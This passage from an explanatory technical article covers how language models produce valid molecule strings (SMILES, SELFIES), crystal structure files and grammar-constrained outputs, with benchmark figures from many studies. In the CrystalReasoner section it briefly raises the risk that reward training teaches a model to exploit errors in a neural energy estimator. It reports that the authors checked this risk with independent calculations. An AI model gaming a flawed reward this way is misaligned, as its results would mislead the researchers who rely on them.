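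In tests on 3,034 problems with models of six sizes, repair raised the share of outputs whose equations and code agreed from 43.2 to 88.2 percent. The share that agreed and also had the correct answer rose only from 25.2 to 40.2 percent, so more than half of the matching pairs still gave a wrong answer. Equations and code can agree but omit the same requirement, a problem that also arises when a model translates a theorem into formal mathematics. To catch such omissions, ORSMT can check both against requirements taken from the original request, but software has to translate those requirements too, and any it cannot translate remain unchecked.

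## Molecules written as text

Language models write molecules in text notations, where one wrong symbol can make the whole string invalid. The most common notation is SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System), which David Weininger introduced in 1988. Free chemistry programs such as RDKit can check almost instantly whether a SMILES string describes a molecule that obeys the basic rules of bonding, but not whether it is the molecule the user wanted.

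### Reading a SMILES string

One SMILES string for benzoic acid, a common food preservative, is

`OC(=O)C1=CC=CC=C1`

The letters stand for atoms, here oxygen and carbon. Neighbouring atoms share a single bond unless a symbol between them marks a double bond (=) or a triple bond (#). The parentheses hold a branch, so the second oxygen has a double bond to the first carbon, and the string then continues from that carbon. The two 1s label atoms that also share a bond, which closes the last six carbons into a ring. The string leaves out hydrogen because software fills every unused bond with a hydrogen atom.

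In a valid string, every opening parenthesis has a closing one, every ring digit has a partner, and no atom exceeds its valence, the number of bonds it can form. If a parenthesis or ring digit is unpaired, software can't work out which atoms connect. A string can also be grammatically perfect and still describe an impossible molecule. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (Tao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example `C#C=C`, whose middle carbon would have five bonds. The molecule `C=C=C` does exist, because its middle carbon has only four.

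In another of their examples, a model had to write a version of tetralin, which consists of two six-membered rings that share a side. The description called for methyl groups (a carbon with three hydrogens) at positions 1, 1 and 6. The model's answer was

`CC1=CC2=C(C=C1)C(CCC2)(C)C)`

Both ring digits appear twice and no carbon has more than four bonds, but the string has three opening parentheses and four closing ones. The last character is an unmatched closing parenthesis, so RDKit rejects the string. Without that character, the string describes exactly the requested molecule.

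A parenthesis or ring digit can be many tokens away from its partner, so the model has to keep track of which ones are still open. About half of the invalid strings that Tao and colleagues collected from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had mismatched parentheses, and about 22 percent had valence errors. Specialised chemical models make different mistakes. In *Chemical Language Models for Natural Products* (2026), unclosed rings caused 43 to 51 percent of the errors, depending on the model, and unmatched closing parentheses caused 11 to 24 percent. Natural products often have many rings, which may explain part of the difference.

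### A notation without invalid strings

Krenn, Häse and colleagues (2020), in *Self-referencing embedded strings (SELFIES)*, designed a notation in which every sequence of symbols decodes to a valid molecule. A conversion program reads the symbols from left to right and keeps count of the bonds that the latest atom still has free. Suppose that a symbol asks for a bond of order $b$ (1 for single, 2 for double, 3 for triple), the previous atom has $n$ bonds free, and the new atom can form $v$ bonds. The program then makes a bond of order

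$$b'=\min(b,\,n,\,v)$$

which leaves the new atom with $v-b'$ bonds. Krenn and colleagues illustrate this with the string `[F][=C][=C][#N]`.

| Symbol | Free bonds on previous atom | Bond made | SMILES so far | Free bonds on new atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[F]` | – | – | `F` | 1 |
| `[=C]` | 1 | single | `FC` | 3 |
| `[=C]` | 3 | double | `FC=C` | 2 |
| `[#N]` | 2 | double | `FC=C=N` | 1 |

The second symbol specifies a double bond, but fluorine can form only one bond, so the program makes a single bond. Likewise, the nitrogen gets a double bond instead of a triple one. A hydrogen fills the bond left over at the end.

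SELFIES has no parentheses or ring digits to pair up. After a branch symbol, the program reads the next symbol as the length of the branch. After a ring symbol, it reads the next symbol as the number of atoms to count back to close the ring, and it closes the ring only if the atom there can form another bond.

Krenn and colleagues tested the robustness of SMILES and SELFIES by making random changes to strings for the drug MDMA. The SMILES string was valid in 26.6 percent of cases after one change and 3.7 percent after three. The SELFIES strings were always valid, although they differed more from MDMA with each change.

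One drawback of SELFIES is that a symbol's meaning depends on its position. `[#N]` is usually a nitrogen atom, but after a ring or branch symbol it stands for the number 4. *Bidirectional reinforcement learning neural network for constrained molecular design* suggests that such double meanings make SELFIES harder for a model to learn. Another drawback is that a mistake produces a different molecule instead of an error message.

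### GPT-4 with both notations

Tao and colleagues had GPT-4 write molecules from descriptions in ChEBI-20, a standard collection of about 33,000 molecules with captions. Each prompt contained ten solved examples. The similarity score in the table is the number of small fragments that two molecules share divided by the number that occur in either, so it runs from 0 to 1. It covers only valid outputs.

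| Method | Valid | Exactly right | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with SMILES | 89.9% | 28.0% | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 with SELFIES | 100% | 17.9% | 0.54 |
| SMILES, then correction by GPT-3.5 | 98.1% | 28.0% | 0.71 |
| SMILES, then repair by SmiSelf | 100% | 28.2% | 0.72 |

With SELFIES, the model produced no invalid outputs, partly because the software deleted any symbols outside the notation, but the number of correct outputs fell by more than a third. Tao and colleagues point out that SMILES is much older and so probably far more common in the model's training data. They also cite earlier evidence that SELFIES is harder to learn, since models needed many more SELFIES than SMILES strings to reach the same quality.

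Language models then tried to correct the invalid SMILES. The model received the faulty string and the description, and RDKit tested each attempt until one was valid or the attempts ran out. When GPT-3.5 corrected its own strings, the valid share rose from 88.7 to 96.7 percent, but the share of exact matches rose only from 13.9 to 14.1 percent. Its corrections to GPT-4's strings produced no measurable gain in exact matches, and the average number of single-character edits needed to reach the correct string rose from 17 to 22. The model was probably rewriting molecules where a small fix would have been enough.

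### Repair through a molecular graph

SmiSelf, Tao and colleagues' repair program, uses fixed rules and no language model. It reads the faulty string with a tolerant parser, which skips errors such as an extra parenthesis and builds a graph of atoms and bonds. It then converts the graph into SELFIES, whose rules remove any excess bonds, and converts the result back into SMILES.

One example of an invalid string is `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1=C(=O)O)`. The parser drops the unmatched last parenthesis. The final carbon of the ring already has three bonds within the ring, so the double bond that follows would give it five. The SELFIES rules reduce that double bond to a single bond, which gives `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`, the string for aspirin.

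SmiSelf made valid all of the roughly 10 percent of GPT-4's strings that were invalid, but this raised exact matches by only 0.2 percentage points, so roughly one repaired string in fifty was the requested molecule. The averages in the table imply a similarity of about 0.53 for the repaired molecules, compared with 0.74 for those that were valid from the start and about 0.39 for strings that GPT-3.5 had corrected.

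A user can filter out invalid strings instead of repairing them. This leaves a tenth of the requests unanswered, but 31 percent of GPT-4's valid SMILES were exactly right. A repaired string is almost certainly wrong, though often similar to the right answer, so a program that repairs strings should mark the ones it has changed.

Repair is much more useful when many answers are acceptable. Tao and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to write 100 acrylates, a class of molecules used to make plastics. Of the 100 strings, 23 were valid, and 19 of those were acrylates. After repair with SmiSelf, all 100 were valid and 83 were acrylates, so the repaired molecules were acrylates about as often as those that were valid from the start. If invalid strings had been discarded instead, the model would have had to write more than four strings for each valid one.

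Putting the grammar of SMILES in the prompt raised the share of acrylates that were valid to 97 percent, but it lowered the share for isocyanates, another class of building blocks, from 94 to 71 percent.

### The case for invalid strings

Skinnider (2024), in *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models*, argues that researchers should stop trying to prevent invalid output. The paper's models are far smaller than GPT-4 and train only on molecules. They must produce new molecules that resemble the training set, so there is no single right answer.

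Skinnider trained 90 models on SMILES and 90 on SELFIES. In the main comparison, the SMILES models wrote valid strings 90.2 percent of the time, and the SELFIES models always did. But after invalid strings were filtered out, the new molecules from the SMILES models were closer to the training set than those from the SELFIES models. The main measure of closeness was the Fréchet ChemNet distance, which compares two sets of molecules by how a neural network represents them.

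The proposed explanation is that models tend to assign low probability to the invalid strings they generate. Skinnider compared the probabilities models assigned to valid and invalid strings, and every major type of invalid string was less probable on average. Invalid strings were longer, which lowers a string's probability, but the difference remained when Skinnider compared the average probability per token. Filtering out invalid strings would therefore remove many of a model's poorest outputs.

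This is only a correlation, so Skinnider also changed the rules of SELFIES. One version, "Texas SELFIES", allows carbon to form five bonds, and another has no valence limits. The models' strings stayed the same, but strings that the normal rules would have repaired could now decode to impossible molecules, which RDKit discarded. The remaining molecules resembled the training set more closely with Texas SELFIES, and more closely still without valence limits. Because only the treatment of faulty strings differed, this is good evidence that discarding them works better than repairing them for matching the training set. SMILES models still generally did better, so SELFIES has disadvantages besides its repair rules.

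The repairs also consistently distorted the output. SELFIES models produced too few aromatic rings, such as the one in benzoic acid, and too many other rings. *PROFIS*, which describes a system that designs molecules for a chosen biological target, reports a similar problem with SELFIES and gives a likely reason. SMILES can mark an aromatic ring with lower-case letters, as in `c1ccccc1`, while SELFIES uses alternating single and double bonds, so one wrong bond makes the ring non-aromatic. Blocking tokens during generation can also distort a model's output.

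To test whether this bias limits what a model can discover, Skinnider used GDB-13, a database of about 975 million possible drug-like molecules with at most 13 atoms other than hydrogen. He trained each model on 100,000 of them and had it generate 100 million strings. The SELFIES models produced more valid molecules, but many were outside the database. The SMILES models found a significantly larger share of the molecules in it.

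Filtering molecule strings takes little computation. RDKit took an average of 7.5 minutes to read a million strings on one processor, and a small model can easily generate more to replace those discarded. With a large commercial model, though, the user pays for every discarded string.

The inventors of SELFIES do not seem to have replied to Skinnider directly. *Molecular graph representations and SELFIES*, a blog post by Krenn, Lo and colleagues from before Skinnider's study, described results that they took as strong signs that computers "understand" SELFIES more easily than other notations. In the 2020 paper, Krenn and colleagues took 10,000 samples from another type of generator. The best version with SELFIES produced 7,889 different valid molecules, and the best with SMILES produced 1,855. This doesn't contradict Skinnider, because a model can produce a great variety of molecules that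 look unlike the training set. Skinnider accepts that guaranteed validity can matter more in some uses, such as searching for a molecule with a desired property.

Another result suggests that the argument has limits. SmiSelf brought GPT-4's output closer to the set of requested molecules, lowering the same Fréchet distance from 0.41 to 0.31. This is probably because GPT-4 was asked for particular molecules. Discarding its failures probably removed many of the longer and more complex ones, and even an imperfect repair puts something similar back. When a model generates freely, another sample can replace a discarded one.

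The other result concerns DeepSMILES, a version of SMILES that needs no paired parentheses or paired ring digits but can still produce invalid strings. In *Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations*, models wrote valid fragments 54.2 percent of the time with DeepSMILES and 43.5 percent with SMILES. The valid fragments were almost equally similar to the correct ones, averaging 0.66 with DeepSMILES and 0.67 with SMILES. If invalid strings count as zero, the averages are about 0.36 and 0.29, so the higher validity was a real improvement. Skinnider's evidence is therefore mainly against silently repairing invalid strings, and much less against helping a model write fewer of them.

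### Validity in newer models

The leading general models now fail less often than GPT-4, which had a 10 percent failure rate. *MolLangData* (Cai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 expert-written descriptions that specify a molecule's complete structure. The models wrote SMILES without a checker.

| Model | Version or release date | Valid | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 76.0% | 56.0% |
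| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 93.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 95.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 100% | 93.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 99.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 99.0% | 82.5% |

With 200 descriptions, each molecule accounts for half a percentage point, so small differences between the top models mean little. In under a year, the share of invalid strings from OpenAI's best model fell from about a quarter to almost zero. Newer models have since replaced several of the models tested.

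Smaller models fail more often unless they have special training. Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, wrote valid strings for 28.0 percent of the same descriptions and the right molecule for 17.0 percent. Cai and colleagues trained it first on correct answers from larger models and then with rewards. They penalized invalid strings, rewarded valid ones more the closer they were to the target, and added a bonus for exact matches. After this training, 97.5 percent of its strings were valid and 72.0 percent were exactly right.

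Results on the older ChEBI-20 captions are lower. In *Mol-Debate* (2026), GPT-5 mini wrote valid strings 79.4 percent of the time, and only 17.7 percent of its answers were exact matches. That is worse than GPT-4 in Tao and colleagues' test, but GPT-4 had ten solved examples in its prompt. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) reported 91.6 percent validity for GPT-5.4-Mini and 97.6 percent for ChemDFM-R, a chemistry model with 14 billion parameters. ChemDFM-R depended on SMILES and produced no valid molecules in three other notations. Another chemistry model, *BatGPT-Chem*, reached or came close to 100 percent validity when proposing starting materials for a given molecule.

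SELFIES remains a poor choice for general models. Raja and colleagues compared nine notations on 16 models. When the models wrote molecules from captions, SELFIES was among the best notations for only 3 of them, while ordinary SMILES and systematic chemical names were each among the best for 9. SELFIES strings were also longer, with a median of 101 tokens compared with 28 for SMILES.

### Valid, correct, stable and makeable

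As invalid strings become rarer, a larger share of the remaining errors are valid molecules that don't match the request. In Cai and colleagues' test, GPT-5 wrote 48 invalid strings and 40 valid but wrong ones, while Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote 2 invalid strings and 33 valid but wrong ones. A validity checker would catch more than half of GPT-5's errors but few of Gemini's.

One model can write valid SMILES more often than another but write the right molecule less often. Raja and colleagues found that Phi-4, a small open model, wrote valid SMILES 71.2 percent of the time and the right molecule 1.6 percent of the time. For a version of Phi-4 trained to reason, the figures were 32.4 and 4.8 percent.

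A string can contain a wrong ring digit and still be valid. *From Answers to States* (2026) describes a task in which Qwen3.5-Plus had to replace a fluorine atom with a pyrrolidine ring, which has four carbons and a nitrogen. The model put the ring in the right place but labelled it with the digit 1, which the larger molecule was already using. RDKit could read the string but counted nine rings instead of the seven the model had stated.

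For example, the string `C1CC(N2CCCC2)CCC1` describes a smaller molecule, a six-membered carbon ring with a pyrrolidine ring attached. If the model reuses the digit 1 for the second ring, the string becomes `C1CC(N1CCCC1)CCC1`. The first two 1s now pair with each other, as do the last two, giving a four-membered ring fused to a nine-membered one. Every digit still has a partner, no atom has too many bonds, and the chemical formula is the same.

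When the right structure is known, a program can compare it with the model's answer. This comparison is less useful for design tasks, which ask for a molecule with a certain property, because several molecules may have that property. *MolDeTox* (2026) asked models to edit toxic molecules to make them less harmful. GPT-5.2 wrote valid SMILES 93.0 percent of the time, but its accuracy was 3.5 percent. Strict marking may partly explain the low accuracy, since more than one edit can make a molecule less toxic.

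A valid molecule may also be too unstable to use. Cyclobutadiene, `C1=CC=C1`, breaks no valence rule, but its four-membered ring is so reactive that the free molecule survives only at extremely low temperatures. RDKit's validity test does not check stability. PROFIS, when used with SELFIES, produced valid molecules with heavily strained rings and atoms connected in ways that may be unstable or unrealistic.

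*ConfRetro* is a specialised model that proposes starting materials for making a target molecule. Of its first proposals, 99.8 percent were valid and 90.7 percent also passed a round-trip test, in which a second program predicts what the starting materials would produce and checks whether it is the target. Of its ten best proposals for each target, 97.0 percent were valid and 69.0 percent passed the round-trip test. The second program can also be wrong, so a chemist still has to run the reaction to know whether it works.

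## Crystal structures and their symmetry

SMILES describes a molecule by its bonds. A crystal repeats the same arrangement of atoms in every direction, so scientists describe it by the positions of the atoms in one repeating block, called the unit cell. Language models can write these positions as text, but the resulting structure often lacks the symmetry the user asked for.

### What a crystal file contains

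The standard format for crystal structures is the Crystallographic Information File (CIF). It gives the lengths of the unit cell's three edges, the angles between them, the crystal's symmetry, and the element and position of each atom. Positions are fractions of the edges, so (½, ½, ½) is the centre of the cell.

In an ionic crystal, the charges must sum to zero. Sodium has a charge of +1 and chlorine −1, so table salt has equal numbers of each. This rule suits metals less well because their atoms share electrons and have no fixed charges. Atoms also can't be too close together, and a common test requires at least 0.5 ångström between them (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Their positions must also fit the stated space group, which is one of 230 possible sets of rotations, reflections, shifts and other movements that leave a crystal looking the same.

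Rock salt, the crystal form of table salt, belongs to space group 225, which includes shifts by half the cell along any two edges at once. A sodium atom at (0, 0, 0) therefore needs copies at (0, ½, ½), (½, 0, ½) and (½, ½, 0). Places that symmetry makes equivalent belong to the same Wyckoff position. Crystallographers label this one 4a, where 4 is its multiplicity, the number of atoms it adds to the cell. The chlorine atoms occupy 4b, which includes the centre of the cell. *Generative AI for Crystal Structures* (De Breuck, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,771 Wyckoff positions across all the space groups.

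The same shifts apply to an atom anywhere in the cell, so every site in group 225 comes in a multiple of four in the conventional cell, the cube that crystallographers usually draw. A cell with six sodium atoms is therefore impossible. A cell with twenty is also impossible, even though twenty is a multiple of four, because positions 4a, 4b and 8c hold only 16 atoms together and every other position holds at least 24. Those three positions have no adjustable coordinates, so each can be filled only once.

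Symmetry also reduces how many numbers are needed to describe a crystal, often by a lot. *CrystalReasoner* (Wu, Falletta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Rb₂SnCl₆, which belongs to the same space group as rock salt. Describing its smallest repeating cell without symmetry takes 33 numbers, three for each of the nine atoms and six for the cell itself, but with symmetry it takes only two, the size of the cell and one coordinate for chlorine, which occupies position 24e. A model that writes all 33 numbers has to make the other 31 consistent with these two.

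### Writing every atom directly

In *CrystalICL*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, for a crystal of SnReN₃ in space group 221. It listed four nitrogen atoms instead of three, and their positions did not fit the symmetry. For example, the symmetry requires the atom at (0, ½, 0) to have copies at (½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½), but the model listed neither.

Specialised models do better, though it is unclear how much better. A review by De Breuck and colleagues reports that around 53 percent of the structures from an early one, CrystaLLM, had valid symmetry. Its developers, Antunes, Butler and Grau-Crespo (2024), report a far higher figure in *Crystal structure generation with autoregressive large language modeling*. When the model wrote files for about 10,000 test materials, the atoms matched the declared space group in 98.8 percent of cases, and 93.8 percent of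 the files passed every validity check. The review does not explain its lower figure, so the original measurements are better evidence. But the developers' test was fairly easy, because some of the materials may differ from one of the two million training examples only by a substituted element. On a separate set of 70 materials, most of them from recent literature, the model wrote no valid file in 100 attempts for 14 percent of the materials.

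Results from 2026 also vary widely. *CrystalAR* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists validity rates of 15.4 percent for LLaMat3-CIF and 84.4 percent for LLaMat2-CIF, two language models of similar size. A third language model, PLaID++, reached 96.0 percent after software adjusted its structures to lower their energy. *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* notes that the usual ways of splitting text into tokens are often ill-suited to crystal files.

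Requests for a particular symmetry are harder to meet. Wu and colleagues retrained an earlier method, CrystalTextLLM, which lists every atom separately. Of its structures, 87.7 percent passed the basic geometric checks, but only 33.5 percent had at least the requested symmetry. These language models have at most 8 billion parameters. The leading general models may do better, since nearly all the molecule strings they now write are valid.

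### One atom for each site

Wang and colleagues changed the notation so that the model writes the space group and then only one atom for each occupied site. Software can work out the positions of the other atoms. The table shows success rates on MP-20, a standard collection of materials with up to 20 atoms per cell.

| Model and notation | Requested formula | Requested space group |
|---|---|---|
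| CrystalTextLLM, every atom listed | 93.9% | 6.4% |
| CrystalTextLLM, one atom per site | 45.1% | 87.3% |
| CrystalICL, one atom per site | 72.2% | 98.8% |
| CrystalICL, one atom per site, three examples in the prompt | 88.7% | 99.1% |

The new notation largely solved the symmetry problem but made the formula harder to get right, probably because one line of text can now stand for 4, 8 or 24 atoms. The model has to choose sites whose multiplicities add up to the requested atom counts. CrystaLLM's files also state a multiplicity for each site, which may help explain its high symmetry scores.

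The examples in the prompt helped only when they were relevant. In a related test, CrystalICL got the formula right 73.9 percent of the time without examples and 74.4 percent with three random ones. The rate rose to 92.1 percent with examples that met the same condition, such as a formula of the type ABC₃. The model may have copied the arrangement of sites from these examples.

### NextCrystal: search and projection

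*NextCrystal* (Mu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a search program to make the multiplicities add up to the number of atoms of each element in the cell, which the user specifies. A first model estimates the probability of each of the 230 space groups. The paper calls this model a language model because of its architecture, but it chooses from a list instead of writing text.

A second model then estimates, for each atom, the probability of every Wyckoff position in the chosen group. Taking the likeliest position for each atom separately can break the multiplicity rule. Suppose that a rock salt cell has four sodium atoms. For three of them, the model gives 4a a probability of 0.6 and 4b 0.4, and for the fourth it gives 4a 0.45 and 4b 0.55. Choosing atom by atom would put three on 4a and one on 4b, which is impossible. The program instead looks for the assignment that maximises

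$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(l_n)$$

where $l_n$ is the position given to atom $n$. It accepts only assignments that place every atom and in which the number of atoms of each element on each position is a multiple of that position's multiplicity. Putting all four sodium atoms on 4a has a probability of 0.6³ × 0.45, or about 0.097, compared with 0.035 for 4b, so the program chooses 4a.

This condition alone would allow eight sodium atoms on 4a, because eight is a multiple of four, but 4a has room for only four. The program must therefore also fill each position without adjustable coordinates no more than once.

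Larger cells have too many assignments to compare, so the program uses beam search, which builds assignments step by step and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable unfinished ones. This is fast, but it may discard the best assignment early or keep only assignments that cannot be completed, as with the half-filled exam timetable. CrystalAR, which writes one site at a time, addresses the second problem by tracking the number of atoms left to place. After each site, it subtracts the site's multiplicity from that number and allows only choices from which the remaining atoms can still be placed.

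In NextCrystal's last stage, a diffusion model produces the coordinates. The model starts from random values and removes the randomness in many small steps, while the software repeatedly moves the result to the nearest arrangement with the right symmetry. In group 225, for example, the software makes the three cell edges equal. If an atom that belongs at (x, 0, 0) has drifted to (0.24, 0.01, −0.02), the software returns it to (0.24, 0, 0) and generates its copies from that position.

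A finished structure therefore has the right number of atoms and fits the chosen space group. But the group is itself a prediction, and the software enforces it even when it is wrong, so NextCrystal tries four site assignments in each of the five most probable groups. At least one of these twenty candidates matched the known structure for 81.7 percent of the test materials in MP-20 and 43.3 percent of those in a collection with up to 52 atoms per cell.

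DiffCSP++, an earlier system, also enforces symmetry exactly but takes the arrangement of sites from a similar known material. Its match rate on MP-20 was 74.7 percent, slightly below NextCrystal's, but on Mu and colleagues' measure of stability it scored 36.5 percent, compared with 81.8 percent for NextCrystal. Both systems obey the symmetry rules, so much of this difference probably comes from which sites they choose.

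### CrystalReasoner: constraints first, then rewards

In CrystalReasoner, a language model with 3 billion parameters first describes the intended crystal and then writes the whole file. Wu and colleagues used a conventional program to produce the training texts from known structures. Each text gives the space group, the number of atoms on each site and, where available, the charges. It then describes each atom's neighbours and bond lengths, followed by properties such as volume and stability, and ends with the coordinates.

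For Rb₂SnCl₆, the model correctly balanced the charges, writing 2 × (+1) + 1 × (+4) + 6 × (−1) = 0. But nothing forces the coordinates to agree with the text before them. The model predicted a volume of 273.68 cubic ångströms, then wrote a cell of about 272.2. The cell's three edges should be equal, but the model gave them as 7.27478708, 7.27478685 and 7.27478659 ångströms. The structure still passed because programs that detect symmetry tolerate tiny deviations. The text and the coordinates differed more for less symmetrical crystals.

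Wu and colleagues then trained the model with the reward

$$R = F\,(V + 10\,v\,S)$$

where $F$ is 1 if the file is readable and 0 otherwise, $V$ is a score for passing validity checks, $v$ is 1 if the structure meets the basic ones and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is higher for more stable structures. The validity checks are pass or fail, so they offer little further guidance once the model usually passes them. $S$ changes gradually and keeps rewarding small improvements, which the reward for balancing buses on a power grid did not do.

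| Share of structures | Neither method | Constraints first | Rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the geometric checks | 83.8% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 95.2% |
| With the requested formula | 90.1% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 97.4% |
| With the requested symmetry | 52.1% | 56.4% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| Stable, unique and new | 2.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.7% |

The coordinates depend on the written constraints. Wu and colleagues took requests that the model had answered correctly and replaced the part about formula and symmetry with the corresponding part for another material. The share of structures with the right formula fell from 99.4 to 0.4 percent, and the share with the right symmetry fell from 83.3 to 25.4 percent.

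Some statements in the text look like checks but are poor evidence that the output obeys the rules, as with the checklists in Kruthof's research proposals. In training, every text included a statement that the bond lengths were acceptable, and every charge sum came to zero because the program that assigned the charges returned only neutral results. The model therefore never saw a check fail. Replacing the part of the text that contained the bond-length statement made almost no difference to the results.

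### What is guaranteed and what is only likely

| Requirement | NextCrystal | CrystalReasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Right number of each atom | Enforced by the search | 97.4% |
| Symmetry | Enforced for the group it predicts | 59.1% for the group requested |
| Atoms far enough apart | Learned from examples | 95.2% |
| Charges can sum to zero | Depends on the user's formula | 90.1% |
| Stable | 81.8%, with twenty candidates per material | 4.2% of all structures |

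The stability figures are not comparable because NextCrystal gets twenty candidates for each material. The 90.1 percent score for charges is also hard to interpret, because the request fixes the formula for CrystalReasoner too, and all the versions that Wu and colleagues tested scored between 88 and 92 percent. Many of the failures may therefore come from requested materials that the test handles badly, such as metals.

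Neither the site search nor the projection in NextCrystal prevents atoms from being placed too close together. CrystalAR discards candidates with this problem. CrystalReasoner can handle requests in ordinary language, including for a range of stiffness or thermal expansion. Its output would still need a symmetry check, because about four in ten structures lack the requested symmetry.

### Valid crystals that may not exist

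The usual validity tests are lenient. Sodium and chlorine are about 2.8 ångströms apart in rock salt, but a version squeezed until they were 0.6 ångström apart would still pass the distance test, with balanced charges and perfect symmetry.

Thermodynamic stability is a stricter test. Researchers compare a crystal's energy with that of the most stable combination of known materials containing the same atoms. The difference, called the energy above the hull, is zero or less if no known combination is more stable. On the benchmark that Meng and colleagues used, 91.4 percent of CrystalAR's structures were valid but only 6.0 percent were stable. Of the structures from DiffCSP, which does not enforce symmetry, 95.7 percent were valid and 2.3 percent were stable.

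Such low rates are partly due to the strict threshold. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, yet it lasts indefinitely, so many researchers accept structures up to 0.1 electronvolt per atom above the hull. By that standard, 30.5 percent of CrystalReasoner's structures were stable enough, unique, new and of the requested symmetry. De Breuck and colleagues warn that stability rates are hard to compare across studies because the studies use different thresholds and different sets of known materials.

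CrystalReasoner's reward relies on a neural network's energy estimates, which can also be wrong, and training could teach the model to exploit the errors. Wu and colleagues recalculated the energies of some structures with density functional theory, a slower method based on quantum mechanics. The four versions of the model ranked in the same order under both methods.

A crystal must also withstand small vibrations without changing into another structure. Researchers seldom test this because the calculations take a lot of computing time. Mu and colleagues did so for hafnium oxide, a material used in electronics. NextCrystal generated 887 candidates, of which 11 remained after calculations removed duplicates and unstable structures. One of the 11 had not been reported before. It was 0.033 electronvolt per atom above the hull and passed the vibration test.

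Even a stable crystal may be impossible to make with current methods. De Breuck and colleagues note that this is hard to measure because there is little large-scale data on attempts to make predicted materials. *Closed‐Loop Solid‐State Synthesis Planning for Materials Discovery With Large Language Models* describes using two language models to predict whether four candidate materials could be made. One was trained on structures labelled as possible or impossible to make, and the other on structures labelled as possible to make plus unlabelled ones, which makes sense because a material nobody has made may still be possible to make.

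## Blocking invalid tokens during generation

CrystalAR, one of the crystal generators above, rules out any choice of site that would leave some atoms without a place. Constrained decoding applies the same idea to text. Before the decoder picks a token, software blocks every token that would leave no way to complete a valid text. Developers use this mostly to make models write program code or JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. Unlike SELFIES, a notation in which every string represents a valid molecule, constrained decoding keeps the existing notation and limits what the model can write in it.

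### The mask

Suppose a furnace controller needs a temperature in the form `{"temperature": 350}`. The developer writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines the permitted text. Here it requires an opening brace, the field name in quotation marks, a colon, a whole number and a closing brace. While the model writes, a program called a parser tracks the current position in the grammar. When a number must come next, the software blocks words such as "about", however probable they are. After `350`, it permits only another digit or the closing brace.

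The parser needs only a fixed number of states for a simple pattern such as a date. If brackets can be nested to any depth, it also needs a stack to record which ones are still open.

Let $p(t\mid s)$ be the model's probability for token $t$ after the text $s$, and let $A(s)$ be the set of permitted tokens. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 again:

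$$q(t\mid s)=\frac{p(t\mid s)}{Z(s)}\ \text{ for } t \text{ in } A(s),\qquad Z(s)=\sum_{a\in A(s)}p(a\mid s)$$

In the refund example at temperature 1, blocking the denial leaves the other three tokens with a total probability of 0.981. Dividing by this total raises their probabilities from 0.637, 0.202 and 0.142 to 0.649, 0.206 and 0.145. The mask prevents the denials that would otherwise appear in about 62 percent of texts with fifty such positions.

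### When the guarantee holds

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that every finished output under such a mask satisfies the grammar, because the software lets the model stop only when the text is complete. But a length limit can cut the output off at `{"temperature": 35`, which is not valid JSON. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that masking raised the share of outputs in the requested format from 55.7 to 92.2 percent. Outputs cut off by a length limit may account for some of the remaining 7.8 percent.

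The grammar must also be able to express the rule. A grammar can require a whole number between 0 and 1,200, but it can't check whether 350 degrees is right for the material in the furnace. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the resulting failure "wrong answer, valid schema", where the schema is the description of the required fields.

An ordinary grammar can check that a line of code has the form of an addition, but not whether the program has defined the variables in it or whether they hold numbers. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) built a parser that records each variable and its type, and inserts this information into small grammars as the program grows. Where the program needs text, for example, the parser permits a quotation or a variable that contains text. They also had to handle tokens that span two grammar rules, such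 as an opening parenthesis joined to a brace, because a parser that checks only the start of such a token can let an error through. With further restrictions on the programming language, their method guarantees that the finished program runs without errors. They used it to generate new abilities for characters in a video game.

If two grammars permit the same texts, the software blocks the same tokens with either one, but one grammar can require much more computation. Alpay and Senturk give two such grammars. The work per token stays constant with the first, but with the second it grows with the square of the text's length if the parser keeps every possible reading of the text.

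### Seventeen strings

A mask guarantees a valid text, but it also changes how often the model writes each valid text. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that writes five binary digits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time. A string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros, so the valid strings are 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1.

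The model gives each of the 32 possible strings the same probability. If a user let it write freely and discarded the invalid strings, each of the 17 valid strings would make up 1/17 of the remainder, or about 5.9 percent. With a mask, the model can still write either digit first, because each can begin a valid string, so it writes 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask blocks every 1, and the string must become 00000. That string therefore has a probability of 1/2, and each of the other 16 valid strings has a probability of 1/32.

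The general formula follows from multiplying the rescaled probabilities of all the tokens in a text $x$:

$$q(x)=\frac{P(x)}{W(x)},\qquad W(x)=Z(s_1)\,Z(s_2)\cdots Z(s_n)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the text's probability without the mask, and $s_i$ is the text before token $i$. For 00000, $Z$ is 1 at the first position and 1/2 at the other four, so $W$ is 1/16 and the probability rises from 1/32 to 1/2. For a string that starts with 1, the software never blocks anything, so $W$ is 1 and the probability stays at 1/32. Masking thus favours texts that require a lot of blocking.

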